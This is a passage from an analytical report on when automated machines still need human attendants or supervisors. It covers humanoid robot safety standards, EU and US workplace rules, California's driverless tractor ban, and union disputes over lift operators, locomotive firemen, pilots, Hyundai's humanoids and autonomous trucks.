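| c | 333,000 hours | About 38 years |
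| d | 1 million hours | About 114 years |
| e | 10 million hours | About 1,140 years |

The important safety functions of a full-sized industrial robot typically need level *d*. By the rule of three, proving that a function meets this level through testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, so engineers calculate its failure rate from its parts instead.

Suppose that one sensor circuit fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, which meets only level *b*. The designer adds a second circuit, and a controller stops the robot whenever the two disagree. If the circuits fail independently and the controller compares them every hour, both will fail within the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. But a power surge or a design error may disable both together. If 2 per cent of failures disable both circuits, the pair fails about once in 5 million hours, which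 meets level *d*.

The calculation works because the parts are simple, their failure rates are known, and most of their failures are independent. The software that controls a humanoid robot meets none of these conditions.

### Why humanoids do not fit

Every safeguard described so far ends by stopping the machine. An arm bolted to the floor is harmless once it stops, but a two-legged robot has to keep balancing to stay upright. Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds. One that loses power "can fall over and crush you", Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Wall Street Journal.

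By a rough calculation, an 80-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor releases about 700 joules when it falls. If a person's chest absorbed only a tenth of this over 10 centimetres, the average force would be 700 newtons, about two and a half times ISO's limit for a brief impact. A robot 1.8 metres tall can also hit anyone within about 1.8 metres when it falls. Separation monitoring would therefore have to keep people that far away even when the robot was standing still, which defeats the purpose of a machine meant to work beside them.

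The Machinery Regulation was not written with such robots in mind, and some of its requirements conflict when applied to them. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over. Its normal stop must cut the power to its motors, and its emergency stop must work as fast as possible without creating additional risks. A biped that falls when its power is cut can't meet all of these requirements. The regulation does allow an "operational stop" that leaves the power on, provided the control system monitors and maintains the stop. But then somebody has to show that the balancing software is reliable enough to count as a safeguard.

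That is difficult if the software has learned to balance or to recognise people from data. The Wall Street Journal contrasts "deterministic" industrial robots, which follow fixed rules, with "probabilistic" humanoids, which act on statistical likelihoods. The contrast is a little misleading, because a conventional interlock also has some probability of failure. Engineers can calculate that probability from the interlock's parts, but a learned program may fail even when every part is working, because a scene looks unlike its training data.

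Suppose a camera program fails to recognise one person in 10,000, and ten people an hour approach the robot. The program would fail about once every 1,000 hours, which is a thousand times too often for level *d*. A second copy would not help much, because it would probably miss the same people.

A robot on a wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem. Learned software can choose its movements while a conventional scanner and a separate controller stop it when people are near. For a biped, the designer can separate most of the task software, but not the balancing, from the safety functions.

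### What the makers do instead

Humanoids made by Agility, an Oregon company, work inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. Neura Robotics, a German company, says its 176-pound humanoid will try to regain its balance if, for instance, a knee stops responding. If it can't, it is meant to collapse onto itself. This would shrink the area in which the robot could hit someone, but the description comes from Neura's founder. A useful test would have to show that the collapse still works when several joints or the main computer fail at once.

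Dexmate puts its robot's batteries and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Cobot also uses wheels and limits its robots to walking speed and a modest grip. These robots can't handle stairs or rough ground, but that matters little in most warehouses.

Nvidia is selling a safety system for humanoids that uses sensor data to determine whether the robot needs to stop. Amit Goel, who works on robotics there, told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain and the functional brain" need to communicate often. The added information could prevent many unnecessary stops. But the more a safety function depends on the task software, the harder it is to show that a fault in one won't disable the other.

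Makers told the same newspaper that they knew of no humanoid that had seriously hurt or killed anyone. That is weak evidence of safety, since few humanoids are at work and some of them are in cages.

### The standard due in 2028

The existing standards leave a gap where humanoids would work. When BSI proposed a new standard, it explained that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not apply in industry. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards organisation ASTM, Prather adds that the existing standards do not account for untrained users.

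The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover any robot that needs active control to stay balanced, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It is at the committee draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on the text. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the drafting. The Wall Street Journal reported in mid-2026 that ISO expected to publish the standard by mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft as a future European standard.

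The first part of the standard covers only the robot, and ISO plans a second part on how to install it safely in a particular workplace. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it will not cover shops, streets or homes. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction a person controls at all times.

### What European law requires of a supervisor

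The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, whether or not there is a standard for humanoids by then. It contains European machinery law's first rules for *autonomous mobile machinery*, which can travel and work while ensuring its own essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator".

The European Union requires such a machine either to work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles. It must do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Otherwise, a machine with good enough detection does not need a fence.

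"Where relevant", the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person at a distance receive information and alerts. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is switched off. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. These commands may work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operating. The machine must keep performing its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

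This supervisor has less power than Waymo's remote agents, who can suggest a path. The restriction protects against a well-meaning person mistakenly sending a machine into danger. It also limits how much the supervisor can help a robot that is safe but stuck.

The regulation describes supervision as "non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch continuously and one person could look after several machines. Designers must also avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits the evidence that people are bad at such monitoring. The supervision requirement could still outlast the technical need, because a good record doesn't exempt a machine from it. But like Germany's requirement for a technical supervisor for driverless cars, it should add little to the cost of each machine.

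### Human oversight after the 2026 omnibus

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and bring it to a safe halt. The article does not require constant watching, because the level of oversight depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used. A safe halt would, however, be as hard to provide for a biped as any other stop.

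Originally, Article 14 would have applied directly to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly, not including Article 14. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028.

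*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that the aim is to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of the same machine. It says the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the wait until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo" without AI-specific safeguards. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and doesn't brake. The driver stops just in time, but no record shows why the system failed.

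This is partly right. Under the old timetable, the AI Act's rules for safety components in products would not have applied before August 2027, and the omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for other products too. So if the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will arrive about a year later than originally planned, but no later than those for other products.

The Machinery Regulation also covers AI in more detail than the article suggests. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it available for a year. So there should be a record in the forklift example, but the manufacturer only has to keep it for the authorities, and the driver may never see it.

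If a safety function uses machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). But the regulation itself refers to "self-evolving behaviour", so a manufacturer might argue that a program is exempt if it stopped learning before it left the factory.

The definition of a safety function may cause more trouble than the delay. Under the omnibus, it depends on the purpose the provider intended, and AI used solely for automation, convenience or efficiency does not count. A maker of humanoid robots could claim that its balancing software is for walking, even though it also prevents the robot from falling on someone. It is not clear that an authority would accept this.

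### General duties in the United States

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those for guarding dangerous machine parts and cutting off power during maintenance, and on the *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

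Voluntary standards fill in the details. Industry bodies have adopted ISO 10218 as an American standard, and although it is not law, OSHA can cite it as evidence that a hazard is recognised and that employers know how to reduce it. A humanoid that might fall on someone is an obvious hazard, but there is no agreed way to reduce it. Employers therefore have more freedom in choosing precautions, but less assurance that those precautions would satisfy an inspector or a court after an accident.

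OSHA's approach lets a company install a new kind of robot without waiting for permission. An older, more specific rule can prevent this, as in California.

### California's driverless tractors

A California safety rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment, when moving under its own power, to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*, the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop people from jumping off moving machines, both of which had killed or injured field workers.

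A tractor with nobody on board can't crush its driver, so the rule requiring a driver is no longer needed for that purpose. But a driver also watches for people nearby, which is still necessary. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board, which sets California's workplace standards, considered the matter in 2022. According to the board, Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces those standards, argued that the rule applied to self-driving tractors even though it did not mention them.

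The Association of Equipment Manufacturers made the first attempt to change the rule in November 2018, with a petition described in the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board*. The petition failed. In December 2021, the manufacturer Monarch Tractor asked for an exception based on the conditions of a temporary trial that Cal/OSHA had already allowed. The board refused by four votes to three in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer's *Monarch Tractor's Petition for Updated Autonomous Tractor Regulations Denied*.

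Several board members objected that the year-long trial had not involved farmworkers' unions. "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point," the chair, David Thomas, said in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*. At a later hearing, members wanted safety data from Californian farms, according to Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA*. They also passed on workers' fears that a tractor might lose its connection and crush someone, that hackers might take control, or that a sensor might break.

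These questions are reasonable, and engineers can answer some of them. If a tractor stops by itself when its connection fails, losing the connection makes it no more dangerous. Comparing the signals from two circuits can catch a broken sensor. Hacking is harder to guard against, because an attacker may disable several safeguards at once. But an operator in the seat is not an ideal safeguard either, since watching a tractor steer itself up and down a field is likely to produce the inattention that Bainbridge described.

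Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board to reconsider driverless tractor ban* reports that the board at first refused farm groups' requests for an advisory committee, but set one up after Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition in August 2024. Cal/OSHA also said that driverless tractors could work if no workers were in the danger zone, which in practice means empty fields. This condition separates workers from the machine as a factory fence does, but by distance instead of a barrier.

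The committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports don't distinguish them from ordinary ones. Staff set out four options in 2025:

- Allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields where people are working.
- Require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing, much as the DMV does for cars.
- Require Cal/OSHA to approve each machine before commercial use, and companies to report accidents and near misses promptly.
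- Make no new rule for now, and rely on individual exemptions.

The groups disagreed mainly about who should bear the risk while evidence was scarce. The California Farm Bureau pointed out that the ban applies only in agriculture, while similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. A winegrowers' association warned that individual approvals would overwhelm the agency, and proposed letting the machines operate for an interim period while the state gathered data. A representative of the Operating Engineers union wanted more information about incidents and near misses first.

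The demand for Californian data was partly circular, because the rule prevented most of the work that would have produced it. Companies could apply for an experimental exemption, but by 2025 only Monarch had obtained one, though Agtonomy had also applied. The winegrowers' proposal would produce evidence faster, but it would expose workers to machines that nobody had yet shown to be safe around them. Trials with an observer, compulsory reporting and workers' representatives would address the board's main objections at lower risk.

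The board's chair, Joe Alioto, said in 2025 that there would be no decision soon. In 2026, Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Cal/OSHA Advisory Committees* still listed the tractor rule as under study, so a farmer who wants to run a driverless tractor near workers must still pay for a driver or obtain an exemption.

The outcome in Europe might not be any clearer. The Machinery Regulation excludes farm tractors, which have their own approval rules, but covers many other field machines and equipment mounted on tractors.

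### Missing laws or missing instructions

One view is that existing law already covers all these robots. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make humanoids safe even if no standard mentions them, and OSHA's general duty clause applies to any recognised hazard at work. Neither forbids using a humanoid outside a cage if the company can show that people near it are safe.

The opposing view is that without a standard, companies have no accepted way to show that a robot is safe. In Europe, a product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, the manufacturer has to build the whole argument itself, and the customer has to judge whether to believe it. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*, a trade article, says the humanoid industry often names the lack of rules and standards as a main barrier, and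 that buyers of two-legged robots bear the risk of injuries and damage from falls. A cautious buyer will choose a cage because people already know how to assess one.

Both views are largely correct. The law requires robots to be safe, but there are no instructions for meeting that requirement, at least for robots that can fall. Cages are therefore the easiest choice for those robots, though not the only legal one. Makers of wheeled robots can instead use scanners and speed limits, which inspectors already understand.

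The second view is less convincing about attendants. A person standing beside a humanoid can't catch it when it falls, and an emergency stop that cuts the power may make it fall. In factories, the lack of a standard is more likely to keep a fence around the robot than a human watching it. On Californian farms, however, an old rule does keep a person in the seat, even though better options may exist.

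A family can't put a cage around a robot that is supposed to tidy the living room, and nobody at home is trained to watch it. The EU's Machinery Regulation may not cover some household robots, because it excludes household appliances that come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. ISO 13482 may apply, but ISO 25785-1 will not. OSHA's rules protect only employees. A company may have an employee steer the robot remotely for difficult chores, but a distant operator can't stop it from falling on a child if a joint fails. In homes, the missing standard is more likely to leave people with too little protection than to keep an unnecessary supervisor in place.

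## Workers, unions and the machines that kept their attendants

California's tractor rule has survived partly because farmworkers' unions had no part in the trial meant to justify changing it. Workers have defended attendants on new machines for about a century, usually citing safety and usually with their own jobs at stake. Both motives can be sincere, so a more useful question is whether the machine still needed an attendant. The answer differs for lift operators, locomotive firemen and airline pilots.

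### Lift operators

In the popular account, public fear kept lift operators in work for half a century. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) dates the driverless lift to 1900 and describes passengers who stepped in, saw no operator and stepped out again. In September 1945, a strike by New York's operators kept 1.5 million office workers from their jobs. Building owners demanded a change, and the industry tried to win passengers over with a recorded voice, a red stop button, and advertisements showing children pressing the buttons.

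But the early machines were much less capable than this suggests. According to *The History of Operatorless Elevators* (Gray, 2023), they answered one call at a time, so everybody else had to wait. They stopped level with the floor only if they travelled slowly, and passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. This was good enough for private houses and small apartment buildings. In the mid-1920s the manufacturer Otis introduced a system that collected everyone travelling in the same direction. But the version without an operator still had manual doors, and busy buildings typically didn't use it.

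*The Evolution of Elevators* (Nichols, 2018) dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building. Nichols, who works for Otis, presumably means the first fully automatic lift, since simpler ones had run without operators for decades. Time's *Goods & Services* reports Otis's claim that its new electronic system made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time and cost only 2.5 per cent more than lifts with operators.

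So a busy building needed its operators until about 1950. New York had 35,000 operators then and 10,000 by 1963, according to Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). That is a fall of about 9 per cent a year. The Empire State Building still employed 100 operators when its managers decided to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and dismiss 65 people. The managers expected to recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of at least $6,000 a year for each post cut.

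An investment that pays for itself so quickly would probably have made sense some years earlier, so habit, tenants' nerves or the union may have delayed it. In Chicago the union appealed to tenants in 1953. Its president argued that rents wouldn't fall and that operators prevented robberies and assaults, according to a newspaper report reproduced by Pessimists Archive. In New York, some young women felt less safe and refused to board an empty lift, although the police had no figures showing that crime had risen. Some buildings installed cameras in their lifts, so that one doorman watching the screens from the lobby could provide some of the security that had once required an operator in every lift.

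In busy buildings, then, operators outlasted the technical need for them by perhaps 10 or 15 years, not 50, and the occupation still disappeared. Quartz's *Automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports the economist James Bessen's finding that, of 270 occupations in the 1950 census, lift operator was the only one automation had eliminated.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

The fireman on a steam locomotive kept the fire burning. Diesels have no fire, and in the early 1930s American railroads ran their first ones with only an engineer, or driver. According to Time, the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy fitted its diesels with a "dead man's control" that stopped the train if the engineer let go of the throttle.

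After the firemen's union threatened to strike, the railroad agreed in 1935 to put a fireman on its streamlined passenger trains. A national agreement in 1937 covered almost all diesels except the lightest. Horowitz, in *The Diesel Firemen Issue on the Railroads*, quotes the union's estimate that this would create about 700 jobs for firemen on locomotives "now being operated with one man".

Independent panels later examined the safety arguments. In 1948 the union wanted a second fireman on large diesels, and a government board found no valid safety reason for one. In Canada, a royal commission under R. L. Kellock investigated whether freight and yard diesels needed a fireman at all:

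- The union said that firemen passed on hand signals from the left side of the train. The commission found that the crew could signal directly to the engineer, with radio or a second set of controls where the view was blocked.
- The union said that firemen watched the track. But a trainman already sat on the same side of the cab, and passenger trains managed with two people.
- The union said that firemen helped with mechanical trouble. The railway no longer expected cab crews to do repairs, and an engineer could stop the train on the rare occasions when an alarm needed resetting.
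- The union said that a fireman could take over if the engineer fell ill. The commission answered that the dead man's control or the trainman could stop the train.

The commission concluded that the fireman was unnecessary. But its reasoning on road freight relied heavily on the trainman, so the conclusion is not evidence that one person in the cab would have been enough.

About 2,475 firemen worked in these jobs at the Canadian Pacific, and the commission adopted the company's plan for protecting them. Anyone hired before April 1953 kept their job until they retired, left or won promotion, and the company did not then replace them. Those hired in the next three years could move to other work on the trains and would still receive a wage if none was available. Those hired later, after the company had announced its intentions, got only preference for other jobs. The union struck against the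 plan in May 1958, but other railway unions did not support it, and it gave up after three days.

American railroads took longer. Congress imposed arbitration in August 1963, and the award that November set out how to reduce the number of firemen, according to the National Mediation Board's *1964 Annual Report* (1964). The award expired in 1966, but the D.C. Circuit held in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (1967) that the reduced crews remained lawful unless the parties changed the rules through bargaining. The two sides were still in court in 1970. Firemen therefore stayed on American freight diesels for at least 25 years after they were no longer needed, because their union's contract required them and the union could stop the trains.

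### The second airline pilot

European rules require two pilots on any commercial jet and on other airliners with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paused work on this idea. According to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025), the research found that an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with present cockpits.

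Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) explain why in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Their team of Dutch and German researchers drew on earlier studies, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments.

Illness is one problem. In a simulation study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become incapacitated. Cameras and heart monitors cannot yet detect incapacitation as reliably as a pilot can, especially if the affected pilot is confused rather than unconscious. The sleeping pilot may also need up to 35 minutes after waking to think clearly. In an emergency the pilots would probably not wait that long, and people are poor judges of whether they are fully awake.

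The second pilot also checks the first one's decisions. In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot returned. Toilet breaks are another obstacle to leaving one pilot alone, because the solo periods would last two to two and a half hours and healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours on average.

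The evidence has gaps. Manufacturers did not share details of the systems they were planning, and one of the experiments had few participants and found no effect of recent sleep on crew performance. The conclusions are the authors' own, not EASA's. But the finding rests on specific things the second pilot does better than any current machine, and the firemen's union could not show the same for firemen.

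Pilots' unions welcomed EASA's pause on single-pilot operations for job security as well as safety, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, goes further than the researchers and doubts that the added risks could ever be managed. On present evidence, the second pilot is still technically necessary.

### Hyundai's humanoids

In early 2026, Hyundai Motor Group announced plans to put Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on its production lines. The carmaker's South Korean union responded that "not a single robot" could enter without the union's agreement. The union later said it was only asking for the discussions its contract already guaranteed, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Robot adoption to see rough road ahead* (2026).

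That contract requires Hyundai to notify the union as soon as the company plans to introduce new machines or technology, and then to form a joint committee on job security for "deliberation and resolution". A labour lawyer told the newspaper that the word "resolution" implies the union could in effect block robots.

Other Korean workers may have gained some of this power from the Yellow Envelope law, which widens the grounds for a legal strike to include management decisions that affect working conditions. Park Ji-soon, a law professor at Korea University, said that unions could now strike against robots. But although employers cannot hire substitutes during a legal strike, another lawyer thought that they could probably run their robots for longer hours. If so, each robot a union accepts would weaken its next strike.

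By June the union was preparing to strike for job protection against Atlas (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It eventually struck for 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. Because the plants run two shifts, production stopped for 120 hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal* gives an industry estimate of 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in lost sales. Hyundai itself estimated more than 1 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*). The strikes were about bonuses as well as robots, so nobody can say how much of the loss was due to Atlas.

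In the settlement of August 25, both sides agreed that the company needs robotics to compete. Hyundai promised to share its plans openly and hire 500 production workers by 2028, and the union won higher pay. The settlement did not ban robots or require anyone to supervise them. Members approved it with 61.55 per cent of the vote, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026).

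The union therefore used its power mainly to get money, information and some new jobs. The harder argument may come later, since Hyundai plans to use its humanoids first in the US state of Georgia, from 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). The company can collect evidence there before it has to persuade the joint committee in Korea.

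### Bills that require a person in the truck

The Teamsters, which represents many American truck drivers, wants the law to require a human attendant in autonomous trucks. Colorado's legislature passed such a bill in 2025, but Governor Jared Polis vetoed it. He argued that driver error is the leading cause of accidents and that more regulation would make roads less safe, according to CBS News' *Coloradans could vote on requiring human operators in autonomous trucks*. Nate McCarty, a Teamster who has driven trucks for 22 years, replied that professional drivers are much safer than the average motorist. Both claims may be true, but neither shows whether having a person watch an automated truck makes it safer.

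In 2026 the union backed a new bill that would let Colorado's voters decide whether automated commercial vehicles over 26,000 pounds must have a human operator. The requirement would expire after five years. The bill exempts self-driving attenuators, trucks with crash cushions that protect road crews by taking the impact when a driver fails to stop. Putting a person in one would make the job more dangerous.

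According to Land Line's *Self-driving trucks roll back into statehouse fights*, legislators in Florida and New York proposed requiring a licensed human in automated trucks, while bills in Missouri would allow trucks with nobody aboard. Kentucky requires a person in automated trucks over 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026, but a new bill would extend the requirement to every fully automated truck.

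California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in heavy automated trucks. Kodiak received the first permit under the state's new testing rules in August 2026, as Herger (2026) reports in *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*. The California Teamsters sued that month. They claim that about 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs because of the new rules, according to Bonk (2026) in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*.

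### What German works councils can block

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, a company's employees can elect a works council. The employer must inform the council about planned technology, including AI, and consult it in good time. If the change would seriously disadvantage much of the workforce, the council can usually insist on a *social plan*, which may include severance pay or retraining, but it cannot forbid the change.

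The council's power over monitoring is much greater. The employer needs the council's consent to introduce equipment that can track how employees behave or perform, and if the two sides disagree, a conciliation committee decides. A robot with cameras and activity logs will often fall under this rule even if the employer doesn't intend to watch anyone. The council can therefore control what happens to the recordings, but it has no general right to insist that a robot keep an attendant.

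In *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey to compare German workplaces with and without a works council. Those with a council had somewhat less digital equipment, but councils appeared to encourage its use where the work was physically demanding. This suggests that councils distinguish between technology that spares people heavy work and other technology, although a survey from a single year can't establish that the councils caused the difference.

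### Injury, job loss and monitoring

Workers who oppose a robot may be worried about getting hurt, losing their jobs or being watched. Keeping an attendant beside the machine helps with only some of these worries.

Robots rarely kill workers. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years. Most involved stationary robots that struck someone while moving under their own power. An attendant may prevent such an accident, but one who has to stand near the machine is also at risk of being struck.

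In warehouses the greater danger seems to come from the pace of work. At many Amazon warehouses, robots carry shelves to a worker who stands in one place and picks out items. Workers walk much less but repeat the same movements more often. In a 2020 investigation, *How Amazon Hid Its Safety Crisis*, the news organisation Reveal reported that targets had risen from about 100 items an hour to as many as 400. Between 2016 and 2019, serious injuries were more than 50 per cent more common in warehouses with robots than in those without.

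Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found more mixed results in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, a statistical study of Amazon's warehouses. Robots were associated with about 40 per cent fewer severe injuries but 77 per cent more minor ones. The two studies may define a serious injury differently, and Reveal's simple comparison could partly reflect other differences between the buildings. Both studies are consistent with robots reducing some hazards while making the work more repetitive. If robots do have these effects, limiting the pace of work would protect workers better than having a person watch the robots.

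In industry as a whole, robots seem to make work physically safer. Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues compared American regions with different exposure to robots in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (2022). An increase of one standard deviation in exposure reduced injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers. But deaths related to drugs or alcohol rose, as did mental health problems. In Germany, they found less physical strain and no significant effect on mental health.

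Fear of losing work may explain part of that difference. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in employment by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues found that robots displaced manufacturing jobs in Germany, but that new service jobs offset the loss. Many existing workers moved to new roles with the same employer, and the harm fell more on young people, who found fewer openings. Canada's settlement with the firemen similarly kept most of the existing workers and closed the occupation to new ones.

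Ravid, White and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. They found that monitoring had no measurable effect on performance and slightly increased stress, so employers have little reason to insist on it. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when employers were open about it and made it less intrusive. This is a problem for supervision, because cameras that check whether a safety operator is watching the road are also a form of monitoring. Such cameras have a much better justification than a system that counts items per hour, especially if the company uses the recordings only for safety.

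*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries. More of them expected robots and AI to improve their safety, pay and autonomy than to worsen them. Workers who felt their employer valued them were more positive. The sample covered workers in general, many of whom had probably never used a robot.

*Pain Points* (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers online in 42 American states. About 41 per cent said they had been injured at work, and 69 per cent said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Workers in pain may have been more willing to answer, and the figures don't isolate the effect of robots.

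### What makes workers trust a robot

For *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) reviewed 29 studies and included 21 in two statistical analyses. Trust depended most on the robot itself, both its performance (including reliability and predictability) and its other characteristics, and only moderately on the surroundings. In the experiments, the average effect was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large enough that the average person in the more favourable condition trusts the robot more than about 76 per cent of people in the other condition. These experiments were mostly short, so they are weaker evidence about people who work beside a robot for years.

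For *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, Sauppé and Mutlu (2015) observed and interviewed people at three factories who worked with Baxter, a two-armed robot with a face on a screen. Workers relied on cues from the robot to understand what it was doing, and these cues were critical to feeling safe near it. Three sites are too few to generalise from, but the finding fits the experiments. A robot that seldom fails may still make people nervous if they can't tell where its arm will go next.

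The evidence that workers want a say is less clear than unions might expect. In a survey experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, the prospect of financial rewards improved attitudes towards automation, while the prospect of more input had no significant effect. But a vague promise of input is worth much less than a seat on a committee like Hyundai's, which can delay a robot. Workers may also value a say mainly because it helps them get money and security.

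Authority to stop the machine probably helps too. Henn calls the lift's red button "the biggest calming device ever invented", although he doesn't measure its effect. The button must also be safe to press, which is difficult with a humanoid that may fall when it loses power. Training should therefore cover when to stop the robot and what happens afterwards. It should also teach workers when to distrust the robot, since they are in more danger if they trust an unreliable machine.

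### Protecting people or protecting posts

Critics see rules that require an attendant as a way to preserve jobs at everyone else's expense. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the Teamsters' California lawsuit "obstructionist". The union says driverless trucks endanger motorists as well as livelihoods.

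A mandatory driver would be expensive. At 40 dollars an hour and 60 mph, the driver would add about 67 cents a mile. Federal rules also limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving before a long break. If regulators applied that limit to somebody who only supervises, a truck with one person aboard could cover about 660 miles a day. A truck that could run without anyone aboard might operate 20 hours a day and cover 1,200 miles. Requiring a driver would waste nearly half the truck's capacity as well as the driver's wage.

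That might still be worthwhile if the person prevented enough crashes. Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones are a good argument for keeping somebody in the cab at first. That argument weakens as the trucks improve and their attendants grow complacent. An expiry date, such as the five years in Colorado's bill, is therefore better than a permanent rule, provided that companies must report what the attendants do and how often they prevent a crash.

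The unions' other argument, that workers should share in the gains, applies even if the machine needs no attendant. A company that saves a driver's wage can afford to pay the driver some of it for several years, but without bargaining or a law it may well pay nothing. Requiring drivers to stay in the cab is a poor way to share the money, because it uses up the saving that would fund their compensation. Canada's railways compensated their firemen without keeping the post forever. Legislators could do the same for truck drivers by guaranteeing the income or jobs of those who entered the trade before driverless trucks were a realistic prospect. They could decide separately, on safety evidence, whether a truck still needs somebody on board.

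## Public trust, blame and liability

Even where no law or union contract requires a person in a robotaxi's driver's seat, passengers can keep one there by refusing to ride otherwise. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports how comfortable 5,119 American adults said in February they would be riding in a driverless car, whether or not they had tried one. Seven per cent would be extremely or very comfortable, 16 per cent somewhat comfortable, and 71 per cent not too or not at all comfortable.

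Attitudes to self-driving cars differ between countries. In a YouGov survey of eight countries, reported in Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, 43 per cent of people in Singapore said they would be very or fairly comfortable riding in one, against 31 per cent in the United States and 20 per cent in Britain. When the Greater London Authority asked Londoners about driverless taxis, 29 per cent supported them and 42 per cent were opposed. The most common worry, at 48 per cent, was how the cars would respond to unexpected situations, and this is also the main argument for keeping a supervisor.

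People object to driverless cars over jobs as well as safety. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) describes an analysis of 4,631 members of Pew's survey panel, about 85 per cent of whom expected driverless cars to cause job losses. A better crash record won't address that concern. An attendant in every vehicle might, but one remote agent for 43 cars would not.

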